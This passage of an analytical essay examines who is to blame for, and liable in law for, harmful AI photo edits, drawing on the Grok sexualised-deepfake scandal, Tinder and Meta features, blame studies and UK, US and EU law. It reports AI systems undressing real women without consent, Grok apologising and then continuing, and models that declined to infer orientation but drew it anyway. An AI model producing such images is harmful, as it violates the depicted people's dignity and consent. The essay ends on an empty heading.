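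With the massacre, the photo is usually enough too. If there are bodies in the street, almost any joke will be at the expense of the dead or the people who mourn them, so the model should decline the joke and offer a factual caption. A photo taken shortly before the killing is harder, because it may show only families standing beside a train. The model then has to recognise the event, or it might make an appalling joke about the railway's punctuality. A user who wants a bitter line about the men who gave the orders, which can be legitimate satire, can easily say so.

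The classmate's photo is the hardest case, although it looks the most ordinary. It might show a girl eating lunch alone, which the model captions "Squad goals". She may well laugh if her friends were late that day, but if nobody in the class will sit with her, the caption repeats the tumbleweed insult. Neither the picture nor the words show which is true, so even a model that combined them perfectly would miss the difference.

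A system with a perfect score on the Hateful Memes Challenge wouldn't help her either, because the challenge's definition of hate leaves out insults to individuals that don't concern a protected characteristic. To judge "Squad goals", the system would need to know how the user and the girl get on, who will see the meme and how the class treats her. It could ask the user, but a bully can lie, and even an honest user may misjudge the joke. Ma and colleagues point out that people outside a targeted group may underestimate how much a meme hurts, and something similar probably applies to popular pupils.

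However, the model chooses the joke, and some jokes need much less context than others. A caption about the size of the girl's sandwich could be taken as a remark about her weight, but one about the grim colour of the canteen walls is safe whether or not she has friends. The model can therefore write something funny without knowing who she is, as long as it jokes about the setting and avoids her body, looks and company, though the joke may be weaker. If the user then asks it to be meaner to her, that request shows that the user wants to mock her.

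## Who is to blame among user, developer and platform

If a pupil asks an AI for a meaner caption about a classmate and posts the result, the pupil, the AI's developer and the platform have all helped to hurt the classmate. That doesn't mean they are all to blame, and whether they owe the classmate anything is a separate question.

### Causing harm, deserving blame and owing repair

Suppose an office worker uses AI to lay out a staff newsletter, and the software smooths the scarred skin in a colleague's photo. The worker caused the change, since it wouldn't have happened without her request, but she isn't to blame if she had no reason to expect it. She should still print a correction, because the false picture went out in her newsletter and she can fix it. A person can also be to blame without causing harm. A man who asks a chatbot to undress his neighbour in a photo has done something wrong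 even if the chatbot refuses.

Philosophers usually hold that people are to blame for a harm only if they had enough control to prevent it and either knew it was likely or were at fault for not knowing. Whether ignorance is culpable depends on how easy it was to check and how much was at stake. If the worker had heard complaints about the software and still didn't take the few seconds needed to compare the two faces, her ignorance would be a poor excuse.

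Two parties can each be fully to blame for the same harm, as when two people push a stranger's car off a cliff. Proving that a user is guilty therefore doesn't clear the company whose software the user chose.

### The user and the camera

The argument for blaming the user has three premises:

1. The user chose the photo and the instruction.
2. The AI system is a tool that carries out instructions, as a camera does.
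3. Anyone who knowingly uses a tool to do harm is to blame for that harm.

X took a similar position on Grok in January 2026. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) quotes the company's warning that people who prompt Grok for illegal content "will suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". This is fair to the users it describes, because someone who asks for a picture of a stranger in a bikini has chosen the victim and knows what the picture is for.

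The comparison with a camera is weak because Grok generated the body under a woman's clothes, which a camera can't photograph. Grok also differs from a paintbrush, which can depict whatever its owner likes but requires the painter to supply the skill and every detail. Grok's users supplied one sentence. Several of Grok's rivals also refused such requests when Reuters tried them, which a paintbrush can't do.

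X's comparison with uploading has a similar fault. An uploader brings X a picture made elsewhere, whereas a person who prompts Grok uses the companies' own software to make one. The user is equally guilty in both cases, but the companies play a much larger part when their software makes the picture.

The argument also doesn't apply to users who asked for something innocent. The man who wanted a dalmatian added to his girlfriend's photo didn't ask for her teeth to be changed. Unless he knew that image editors redraw faces, he had little reason to check them.

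### The developer and the foreseeable mistake

The argument for blaming the developer is that it built a system that adds things nobody requested, could have foreseen that some additions would do harm, and is better placed than anyone else to prevent them.

The obvious objection is that nobody can predict what a model will do with a particular photo. That is true, but a developer can predict how often something will go wrong. Suppose, with an invented rate, that one edit in 10,000 insults the person shown, and that the edits are independent. The chance of at least one insult in $n$ edits is

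$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^n$$

A fault that is unlikely to affect a given user can be nearly certain for the developer. If a model produces an insult in one of every 10,000 edits, a user who makes ten edits has about a 0.1% chance of getting one. A developer whose model makes a million edits will almost certainly see at least one and should expect about 100.

Developers can also find out what kinds of mistakes to expect. Seo and colleagues needed only 84 portraits and 20 instructions to find that three image editors tended to lighten skin. A company that can afford to train an image model can afford a test of that size, so failing to run one doesn't excuse it for not knowing about the pattern.

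Testing a model with hostile requests matters too. According to Indonesia Tribune, Peter Kyle, a former British technology secretary, told the BBC it was "appalling" that Grok had "not been tested appropriately". He had just met a Jewish woman who found an AI-generated image of herself in a bikini outside Auschwitz. A user presumably chose that setting, but a tester could have tried similar requests before the public did.

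The claim that the developer is best placed to prevent harm is weak grounds for blame. A developer that can prevent most bad edits may still be unable to prevent all of them, and the developer of an open model can't see or stop what people do with their copies. Blame should depend on which reasonable precautions the developer skipped. The developer of an open model has to take these before release, by testing the model, training away known faults and warning users about the rest. If someone later strips out the safeguards to make a sexual fake, that person deserves most of the blame. A developer that released a model without safeguards has a weaker defence.

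### The platform's defaults, publishing and profit

Critics point out that platforms choose the default settings, publish the results and make money from them. The defaults give a platform a lot of control, because people seldom change a setting they have never heard of. A platform may reply that users were free to change it, but that doesn't help a depicted person who has no account or doesn't know that the setting affects her.

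Platforms also reply that they can't inspect everything people post. This is reasonable for ordinary posts, but not for posts by @Grok, the service's own account. X could have kept each result private until the user chose to share it, as Grok's website did, and fewer abusive pictures would have appeared under the victims' own photos.

Profiting from a product's misuse is weak evidence of blame. A shop makes a small profit on a kitchen knife that someone later uses in a stabbing, but few people would blame the shop. Profit matters more in deciding who should repair the harm. A company that earns money from millions of AI edits can fairly be expected to pay for finding and removing the harmful ones, including some it couldn't have prevented.

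Replying to a post that asked why other AI platforms weren't under scrutiny, Musk complained that the British government wanted "any excuse for censorship". Daisy Dixon, whose photos users had repeatedly altered with Grok to undress her, answered that this deflected attention from violence against women and girls. Even if regulators had overlooked an equally bad rival, that would be a reason to criticize the regulators, and X would still be just as much to blame for its own conduct.

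### Whether the model can be to blame

A model controls its output only in a limited sense, because its response to a harmful request depends on training and instructions that people chose. We blame adults for what they do even though they didn't choose their upbringing, but an adult can notice a bad habit and work on it. An image editor that lightened a woman's skin will have no record of her complaint a few hours later unless someone builds that in.

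Whether a model has knowledge is more contested. A language model can often explain correctly why a picture would humiliate someone, but philosophers disagree about whether this means it knows it. The ability to explain this may also have little effect on what the model does. The models that Datta and colleagues tested declined to judge from a photo whether a person was gay, but then drew the person as "gay" when asked.

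Blaming a model also achieves little. When people accept blame, they normally apologise and stop. On 28 December 2025, the @Grok account posted an image of two young girls in sexualised clothing. It later posted an apology, but it went on posting sexualised images in huge numbers in early January, and only the people running the account could stop it.

### How people blame AI in experiments

People also blame the AI system itself. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked British and American participants to read short stories in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, then rate each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100. In one experiment with about 160 people, the stories differed in how much the user had asked for.

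| What the user asked for | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Make money | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| Neither (the AI chose its own goal and method) | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The stories don't involve images, but the difference between the first two rows resembles the difference between asking for a woman in a bikini and asking only for a wider photo. People mostly blamed whoever chose the harmful method. They also blamed humans more than AIs. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks, the person scored about 94 for blame, compared with 74 for the AI that made the same decision.

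Another experiment, with 159 people in the final sample, added the developer. In one story, the developer had found in testing that the AI could attack banks but released it anyway to beat its competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. Participants' ratings of the developer's blame did not differ significantly between the two, which fits the idea that deliberate ignorance is no excuse. When the user had explicitly ordered the hacking, people still blamed the user more than the developer. Participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame the developer without blaming anyone else less. But when the user had asked only for money, adding the developer significantly lowered the blame ratings for the user, while those for the AI stayed largely unchanged.

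People can blame an AI instead of the company that deployed it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) had 199 Americans act as jurors. Each read two of four stories about accidental harm, such as an AI agent deleting a business's files, and divided the fault among the victim, the user, the AI and the company that deployed it. Of the 190 who passed the checks on both stories, 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one story. One juror gave it 65% of the fault and refused to blame the company separately because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

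The researchers then told the jurors that an AI isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three jurors who had first given identical answers now each divided it differently.

| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror's second answer | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another's | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
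| The third's | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The juror who moved to 55% gave the AI's whole share to the company. The one who chose 47% scaled everyone up equally. If the AI had a share $a$ and another party a share $s$, equal scaling gives that party

$$\tilde{s} = \frac{100\,s}{100 - a}$$

which for the company is 40 × 100/85, or about 47%. The remaining juror more than doubled the victim's share and cut the company's.

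In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), the victim or the user took on some of the AI's share. That figure includes jurors who only raised everyone's share in proportion. In 26 of 95 answers (27%), the victim or the user gained more than proportional scaling would explain, so this smaller figure is better evidence that blame shifted. It is still worrying for people in photographs, who are often told they shouldn't have posted the picture. A teenager who shares a photo of herself helps cause what follows only in the sense that nobody could have edited a photo they never saw. She isn't to blame, because posting a photo is an ordinary thing to do and the harm came from what other people decided to do with it.

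Nguyen and colleagues also compared the percentages of fault jurors assigned with their answers about who had caused the harm, who had a duty to prevent it and who could have done so. When these answers implicated one party more than another, jurors gave that party at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% with randomly shuffled shares. But when the answers implicated two parties equally, their shares were within 10 points of each other only 37% of the time. So people are fairly consistent about who deserves more blame, but much less consistent about how much more. In a real case, people can probably do no better than rank the parties.

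### When nobody seems to be to blame

Matthias argues in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody is responsible for some harms done by machines. We hold the maker or operator of an ordinary machine responsible because they can predict what it will do. He says they can't predict the behaviour of a machine that learns, even in principle, so we can't fairly hold them responsible for it. Society must then either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept this gap in responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* names the philosopher Robert Sparrow as another defender of this view and gives the example of a self-driving car that hits someone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the less people can control a technology, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible.

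The best reply is that someone can be blamed for a harm without having predicted the exact event. A person who lets a dog that bites run loose in a playground can be blamed when it bites a child, even if they couldn't have said which child it would bite. A developer that knows its image editor sometimes undresses women is in a similar position. Developers also usually finish training an image editor before release, so they can test the same model that the public will use.

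Matthias's argument still has some force when nobody had reason to expect that kind of failure. There may then be no one to blame, although somebody can still owe an explanation and a correction. The developer can't use this excuse for long, because they know about the problem after the first public complaint.

Blame is also hard to assign when everyone involved did only a little. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about government officials in 1980, called this the problem of many hands. An edited photo in a newspaper may involve a model's developer, a designer, a picture editor and a producer. The designer trusted the software, the picture editor trusted the designer, and the producer had no reason to doubt either of them, so each seems to have an excuse and no one seems to be to blame.

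One way to assign blame is to ask what each person could have done. If three people each catch 80% of false changes, and their misses are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of them (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If each assumes that another has checked, no one checks and every false change gets through. The people who relied on one another may each deserve only mild blame. The manager who set up the process deserves more, because assigning someone to compare the picture with the original was part of the manager's job. If the organisation has no such manager, its leaders are to blame for that.

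### A dress, a bikini and a handbag

Software added the bare midriff in Nine News' picture of Georgie Purcell, and nobody admits to asking for it. Nine still bears the most blame, because it decided to broadcast the picture and its staff could see that the tool had filled in a real woman's body. They had only a cropped photo to compare it with and may not have known what she was wearing, but they should have known that the software had no information about that either. They could have looked for a wider photo or used a different layout.

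Adobe's reply that a person must have approved the change supports this ranking, but it doesn't explain why its tool kept adding briefs or bare skin below women's professional portraits in Crikey's informal test. Adobe should have run such a test itself, if it hadn't already. Its share of the blame is smaller than Nine's because it didn't choose the photo or broadcast the result.

In the Grok case, the user bears the most blame for any single picture, because he chose the woman and asked for the humiliation. X and xAI bear the most blame for the millions of pictures as a whole, because they could have stopped them and no user could. By their own account, they began investigating eleven days before they started to block sexualised edits, so they kept @Grok running when they had reason to know about the problem. The developer and the platform would find it hard to blame each other, since both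 are Musk's companies.

Olivia Reingold's photo of a designer handbag is different because she presented it as evidence about El-Sayed's supporters. She had the original and could have compared it with the edited version in a minute. As a reporter, she is therefore to blame for not knowing about the changes, though someone brightening a holiday photo perhaps wouldn't be. OpenAI deserves some blame if its software lets people believe that "sharpen" will only sharpen a photo. But Reingold bears the most, because she wrote the post and chose to use the picture as proof. The obvious remedy is to publish the unedited photo. Her fault is fairly modest, since she may well have been right about the brands.

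### When the platform acts unasked

Users bear almost no blame when a platform edits their photos on its own initiative. In 2026, the dating app Tinder introduced Photo Enhance, which automatically altered some profile photos. Users complained of lighter skin, missing freckles and teeth added to closed-mouth smiles, according to *When AI Tries to Improve Us*, and Tinder paused the feature in 13 American states. Global Dating Insights' *Tinder Pauses AI Photo Enhancement Feature After Consent Issues* reports that Jeni Rubin logged in after a month away, found an edited photo and said, "Those are not my teeth". Star Observer's *Tinder Is Using AI to Quietly ‘Fix’ Your Photos* describes its writer waking up to find a live profile picture with waxy skin and a swollen eyelid.

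Tinder's help page *Photo Enhance* tells users that they can compare the two versions and go back to the original, but that they are "ultimately responsible" for what they choose to upload. These users had uploaded the original, and as Foley points out, they could undo the edit only after it was live. The help page also describes an automatic check that the enhanced photo still looks like the user, which suggests that Tinder foresaw the failure that people complained about.

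Tinder's better defence is that more than 90% of the users who received an enhanced photo kept it, and fewer than 0.5% flagged it as inaccurate. Many may have liked their photos, but the first figure also includes users who never noticed the change. If only 90 in every 1,000 had noticed, and all 90 had rejected the new photo, Tinder would still have recorded 91% keeping it. Tinder therefore bears nearly all the blame for wronging both the people whose photos it altered and anyone who judged them by the altered face. A user who noticed the false teeth and kept them to attract more matches would share the blame.

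Foley reports that an independent game developer who bought advertising on Reddit found that Reddit had generated fake screenshots from the game's real ones. Reddit didn't add them to the advert automatically, but the developer feared adding them by carelessly clicking "add all". Reddit is to blame for making that mistake easy, but an advertiser who sees the fakes and runs them anyway is more to blame for misleading players.

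Some Amazon sellers say that AI images appeared in their listings automatically, and one complained that the pictures didn't match the products. If they are right, Amazon bears the most blame, since sellers can't check pictures they don't know exist, though buyers may still blame the seller. Bloomberg's *Amazon AI Tool Offers Merchants’ Products Without Their Consent* (2026) reports that Sarah Burzio, who sells stationery and doesn't use Amazon, discovered that an experimental AI tool had copied her listings there, and that complaints followed.

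Platforms had warning that such features go wrong. Foley recalls that in 2023 Uber Eats added AI pictures to restaurant menus and showed a New York pizzeria's margheritas as pastry tarts. He suggests that companies persist because better pictures keep people on dating apps and make adverts cheaper to produce and more likely to attract clicks. These motives explain why a platform might prefer not to ask users first, though they aren't sinister and users may benefit too.

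On 7 July 2026, Meta launched Muse Image, an image model that let people tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated picture. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reports that the feature was on by default and that Meta didn't notify the people depicted. Public Citizen, an American campaign group, called it an "egregious invasion" of privacy, and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA urged everyone on Instagram to opt out. Meta withdrew the tagging feature on 10 July but kept Muse Image. In an update to *Introducing Muse Image* (2026), Meta said it had meant to give people control over the use of their public content.

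An opt-out gives control only to people who know about it. Meta also defended the feature by citing its protections against violent, sexual and defamatory pictures of real people. If those protections worked, they would have prevented the worst results, but a person can object to a picture that the protections allow, as the girl in the unwanted costume might.

A stronger defence is that Meta had added nothing new, since anyone could already save a public photo and upload it to an image editor. The Heritage Foundation's *Meta Abandons Its AI-Generating Tool, but Public-Safety Guardrails Are Needed* accepts that the function wasn't new, but objects that Meta had made it easier to use on real people. This matters because some people who would type a name on impulse wouldn't bother to find and upload a photo. The misuse of Grok six months earlier had shown the risk of letting users edit a stranger's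 photo with one line of text.

Creative Bloq's *Meta's "regret" over its scrapped AI tool is like a burglar apologising* goes further and argues that launching an aggressive feature, measuring the anger and then retreating looks like a deliberate strategy. It cites a similar retreat by OpenAI over its video model Sora 2. Two retreats are weak evidence of a plan, and companies sometimes misjudge the public. Meta is to blame even if it had no such plan, because it chose the default knowing that it hadn't asked the people in the photos, and it could have asked them first. A user who tagged someone to mock them would be most to blame for that picture, but Meta is most to blame for exposing every adult with a public account to the risk. Its quick withdrawal counts in its favour, although it didn't mention what would happen to the pictures people had already made.

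## Who is liable in law

Lawmakers have concentrated on sexual images made without the consent of the people shown. In England, a man who uses AI to undress a colleague in a photo can go to prison, and in the European Union the company that supplied the tool can be fined millions of euros. If an editor instead lightens the colleague's skin or removes her scars, she will struggle to find a law that anyone has broken.

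### Users who make or share intimate images

| Law | Conduct | State of mind | Longest sentence | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual Offences Act 2003, section 66B (England and Wales) | Sharing an intimate image, real or fake, without consent | Means to share it, without a reasonable belief in consent | Six months, or two years if the aim is humiliation or sexual gratification | January 2024 |
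| Sections 66E and 66F of the same Act | Creating a fake intimate image of an adult, or requesting one, without consent | Means to create or request it, without a reasonable belief in consent | Six months | February 2026 |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Publishing a realistic fake intimate image online without consent | Knowingly publishes it, and either intends harm or causes it | Two years, or three if the image shows a minor | May 2025 |

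England and the United States differ most over images that nobody else sees. If a man makes a fake nude of his adult neighbour and keeps it to himself, he commits an offence in England but not under the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers publishing and threats to publish. Requesting such an image is also an offence in England, so he may be guilty even if the chatbot refuses, though a court would have to decide whether typing a prompt counts as a request. Sexual images of children, including fakes, fall under separate and harsher laws. In England, the maximum sentence for making one is ten years.

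Neither American nor English law punishes every sexualised picture. The American definition requires sexual conduct, sexual fluids or exposed intimate parts, so an ordinary bikini picture doesn't meet it. For the English definition, which is broader, Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, points to section 66D of the Sexual Offences Act. It includes pictures of people covered only by underwear or see-through clothes, and of people doing something a reasonable person would consider sexual. Grok became notorious for requests to put people in bikinis, and lawyers can still argue about whether the English definition includes those pictures, because a bikini covers about as much as underwear but isn't underwear.

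### What companies must do

| Rule | Duty | State of mind | Largest fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | Remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request | None, once the request has arrived | About $53,000 per violation, at the 2025 rate | May 2026 |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | Assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, and remove it swiftly | None | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | March 2025 |
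| Digital Services Act (EU) | Act on reports of illegal content; the largest platforms must also assess and reduce risks | Intent or negligence, for fines on the largest platforms | 6% of worldwide turnover | February 2024, earlier for the first large platforms |
| AI Act, nudification ban (EU) | Don't supply systems that make intimate images without consent | Intended purpose, or a foreseeable result without adequate safeguards | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | 2 December 2026 |
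| AI Act, marking duty (EU) | Mark AI-made or AI-altered content so that software can detect it | None | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for older systems |

The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty applies to services that mainly host what users post. After a valid request, a platform must also make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This helps less with AI edits than with leaked photographs. If ten strangers use AI to undress the same woman in a photo, they produce ten different files, and she may have to find and report each one.

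Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Targeted and Ignored* that European law applies only after the harm is done, relies on victims to find the images, and reserves its strictest duties for the largest platforms, while most of the images are on small sites, often offshore. European law also sets no fixed deadline for removal, whereas the United States and now the United Kingdom require it within 48 hours.

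Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They report that deepfake pornography depicts, or is associated with, 50 members, including about one in six of the women. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women. Many of the other results were pages that advertised AI tools beside a politician's portrait, or search results left over from sites no longer online. The figure of eight is better evidence of how many members had been depicted, but a page that offers a tool for undressing a named woman is serious even before anyone uses it.

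### The European ban on nudification tools

The EU ban is meant to prevent harm before it happens. The Next Web's *EU lawmakers deal to ban AI non-consensual intimate deepfakes* (2026) describes the ban as a direct result of the Grok scandal and reports that 57 members of the European Parliament pushed for it. The final text is in the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act.

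The ban covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activity. The person's consent must be "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and must apply to that particular image. A separate clause bans systems that make child sexual abuse material.

A supplier can break the ban in two ways. One is to offer a system whose purpose is to make such images. The other is to offer a general system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and makes such images as a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification. An image editor that produced one nude by accident in a million edits would probably not meet this description, because nobody could reproduce the result. Grok's private chatbot fulfilled most of the Reuters reporters' requests in mid-January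 and would have come much closer to meeting it, at least for any pictures that exposed intimate parts.

The preamble to the regulation excludes from the ban partially nude pictures that show neither intimate parts nor sexually explicit activity, as well as pictures of cartoonish or physically impossible bodies. A tool that only put strangers in ordinary bikinis would therefore seem to be legal, although such pictures were a major reason for the ban. A tool that only removed Muslim women's hijabs would also seem to be legal.

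The regulation also has an exception similar to OpenAI's transformation exception. Changing an existing intimate image doesn't count as manipulation if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the sexual activity shown. The preamble's examples are changing the background, adding a text heading, and enhancing contrast or brightness, so the exception protects someone who brightens a photo to see it better. But if a generative editor turns a blurred body into a sharp one with invented detail, a regulator could reasonably say that the edit has increased the body's exposure. The exception can also cover cruel edits, such as adding an insulting heading to a picture of a naked woman, because the heading doesn't expose more of her body.

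The ban largely excludes private users. It applies to a "deployer" who uses a system to make the banned material, and the AI Act's definition of a deployer leaves out personal, non-professional use. A man who uses AI to make a nude image of his neighbour for his own amusement is instead subject to his country's criminal law. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to criminalise the sharing of manipulated sexual images by June 2027.

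According to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*, national authorities and the Commission's AI Office enforce the ban, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. On the first day, the Commission sent questions about nudification apps to Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. It is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the biggest nudifier sites were still online that day, though one day is too soon to judge the law.

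### Marking altered pictures

Article 50 of the AI Act requires suppliers to mark synthetic or altered images, audio, video and text in a form that software can detect. It also requires professional users to tell viewers when a picture is a deepfake. The Act's definition of a deepfake covers objects and events as well as people. Openly satirical works need disclosure only in a way that doesn't spoil the work. These duties took effect on 2 August 2026, but suppliers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the marks.

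The marking duty has an exception for systems that help with "standard editing" or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. A brightness slider clearly qualifies. A generative sharpener is harder to classify, because users think of it as standard editing but it can turn a phone in the picture into a gun. The better reading is that the exception depends on what the software did to the picture, not on what the feature is called. Even when a picture is marked, the mark shows only that AI altered it, and most viewers will never run a detector to find the mark.

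### Grok before the regulators

Ofcom opened its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) on 12 January. It covers X's conduct as a platform, including whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content and took proportionate steps to keep people from seeing it. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction.

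Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the UK's Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, provides a search function or produces pornography. When @Grok replied publicly on X, other users could see the picture, and the Act treats content that a user generates with an automated tool as user content. X therefore had duties about it. Those duties may not cover a picture that stays in a private chat with Grok, even though X and xAI's safeguards failed most clearly in the private chatbot.

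In its update of 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the systems for reporting it. It had found that some accounts without age verification could still reach pornography on X, and X fixed this. Ofcom says the fault wasn't directly related to the Grok reports, and it has made no finding on the child-protection duties it set aside. The case still covers X's duties on intimate images and child abuse material, so the narrowing doesn't clear X over Grok. If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that X broke these duties, it will issue a provisional notice and let X respond before deciding. In serious continuing cases, it can also ask a court to order payment firms and advertisers to withdraw from the site, or internet providers to block it.

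The European Commission has been investigating X over Grok under the Digital Services Act since January 2026. Britain's Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, opened another inquiry, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes*.

### Whether Europe needed a new rule

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, doubts that new rules are the best answer when the Commission hasn't vigorously enforced the existing ones. The Digital Services Act already requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. X had filed three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. Vergnolle argues that the reports should have covered it, because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it. In one report, X acknowledged that child abuse material was a "highly adversarial area" but rated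 its spread as low risk. Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025.

Vergnolle asks how the Commission will handle content whose illegality people dispute if it can't enforce the law over child abuse images. This point is persuasive in the case of X. The Digital Services Act's list of risks includes gender-based violence and harm to minors, whether or not a picture exposes anyone's intimate parts, so enforcing the Act could deal with the bikini pictures that the new ban leaves out.

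The argument is weaker for companies other than X. A small nudifier site isn't a very large platform, so it never had to file a risk report, and a developer that hosts no users' posts may have no duties under the Digital Services Act. A rule about tools fills this gap. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, defends the ban by arguing that removing content after the harm is "not nearly enough". But a site that ignores European authorities can ignore the ban too, so app stores, search engines and payment firms may have more effect on it than the threat of a fine. Shultz and colleagues therefore recommend legal duties for all of these companies.

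The Commission can use both laws, the older one against X and the newer one against the tools. The ban is a poor reason to let the investigation of X slow down.

### Grok in the American courts

Women whom Grok users depicted in sexual situations are suing xAI in California in a proposed class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of many. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that a federal judge let them keep their names secret, finding their fear of threats and retaliation reasonable. A judge also refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. Both rulings help the women continue their case, but neither decides whether xAI is liable. The lawsuits that the two American states filed against Musk's companies in November are at an earlier stage.

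xAI has also gone to court itself. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) reports that the company sued one of Grok's users in July over child abuse images. Winning wouldn't clear the company, though, since the law can hold two parties liable for the same harm.

Minnesota went further than federal law by banning nudification services outright from 1 August 2026, with fines of $500,000, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) reports. xAI sued to stop the law. On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to block it, although the US Justice Department had sided with the company, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). His refusal isn't a final ruling that the law is valid.

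Some people who dislike nudification apps also dislike Minnesota's law. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) criticises it as too broadly worded to target only those apps. This is a fair concern about any ban on software with many uses. The EU's drafters addressed it by exempting general systems that have reasonable and adequate safeguards, though this will lead to arguments over what "adequate" means.

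### Whose content is an edited photo?

An American court may have to decide whether Section 230 protects a company before it considers whether the company wronged somebody. Under this 1996 statute, a court can't treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbour on X, the neighbour can sue the user but generally not X. The statute doesn't protect companies from federal criminal law, but it overrides conflicting state laws.

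A service has no such protection for content it provides itself. The statute defines a provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the content, so a user and a service can both be providers of the same picture. The user supplied the photo and the instruction, and the service supplied new pixels. But new pixels alone can't settle whether the service is a provider, because a service also computes new pixels when it shrinks a photo to fit a phone screen.

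In older cases of mixed authorship, courts asked whether the service made a *material contribution* to what was unlawful about the content. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2008. Roommates.com required people looking for a flatmate to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to match them. The court held that the site had helped to develop content that allegedly broke housing discrimination law, but that the site was still protected from liability for whatever users wrote in an open comments box.

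The court also gave an example about editing that applies well to AI. A site that corrects a user's spelling or trims a message for length keeps its protection. But if a user writes that a named person did not steal a painting, and the site deletes the "not", the site has created the libel and loses its protection.

A platform that automatically trims a tall photo to a square would normally keep its protection from liability, even if the photo itself was defamatory, because the crop resembles trimming a message for length. But a crop can also reverse a photo's meaning, much as deleting "not" reverses a sentence's. If a photo shows a man handing a lost wallet back to its owner, and the platform cuts out the owner and adds the label "thief caught", the platform has contributed the accusation. If it only crops the photo, its liability is less clear, since the picture might only hint at a theft.

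A user might upload a head-and-shoulders portrait of a politician, ask for a taller picture, and get back one in which the software has added a body in underwear. The user neither supplied nor requested the underwear. If the picture is unlawful, it is only because of what the software added, so the service has hardly any argument that the content is someone else's. The politician would still have to show that the picture is unlawful, which may be difficult if it isn't explicit and the user never published it.

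A service has a better argument that it didn't develop the content when the user chose the woman and asked for her to be naked. The court in *Roommates.com* said that providing neutral tools isn't developing content, even when people use them for illicit purposes. A search engine, for example, doesn't become the author of a racist search. xAI could argue that its image editor is just as neutral and that the user contributed everything unlawful.

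But neither the user's sentence nor the photo of a clothed woman is an intimate image. The software created the naked body that makes the output unlawful, so under the material contribution test the service should lose its protection.

During a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that content generated by AI might fall outside Section 230. His remark fits the wording of the statute, though it isn't a ruling. Opponents of this reading mainly worry that services without protection will face so many lawsuits that they block harmless edits or stop offering the tool. The person suing such a service must still prove her case, but defending even a weak case is expensive, especially for small companies.

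Plaintiffs may also be able to avoid the question of authorship by challenging a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents whose sons had died in a high-speed car crash sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. The same appeals court held that Section 230 didn't bar the claim, because it concerned the product's design rather than anything Snap had published. A woman whose photo Grok altered to undress her could similarly argue that xAI released a badly designed editor. Vergnolle notes that one complaint against xAI alleges that it lacked "industry-standard guardrails", which is a claim of this kind.

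### Harms that existing law fits badly

Someone whose picture an AI has altered in a non-sexual way must rely on more general laws. Defamation law covers false statements of fact made to others that damage an identifiable person's reputation. In the United States, a private person usually must also prove at least carelessness, and in England the harm must be serious. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires organisations to process personal data fairly and keep it accurate, and lets people demand corrections and claim compensation for damage. Consumer law in the United States and the EU forbids companies from misleading customers.

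#### Unrequested racial changes

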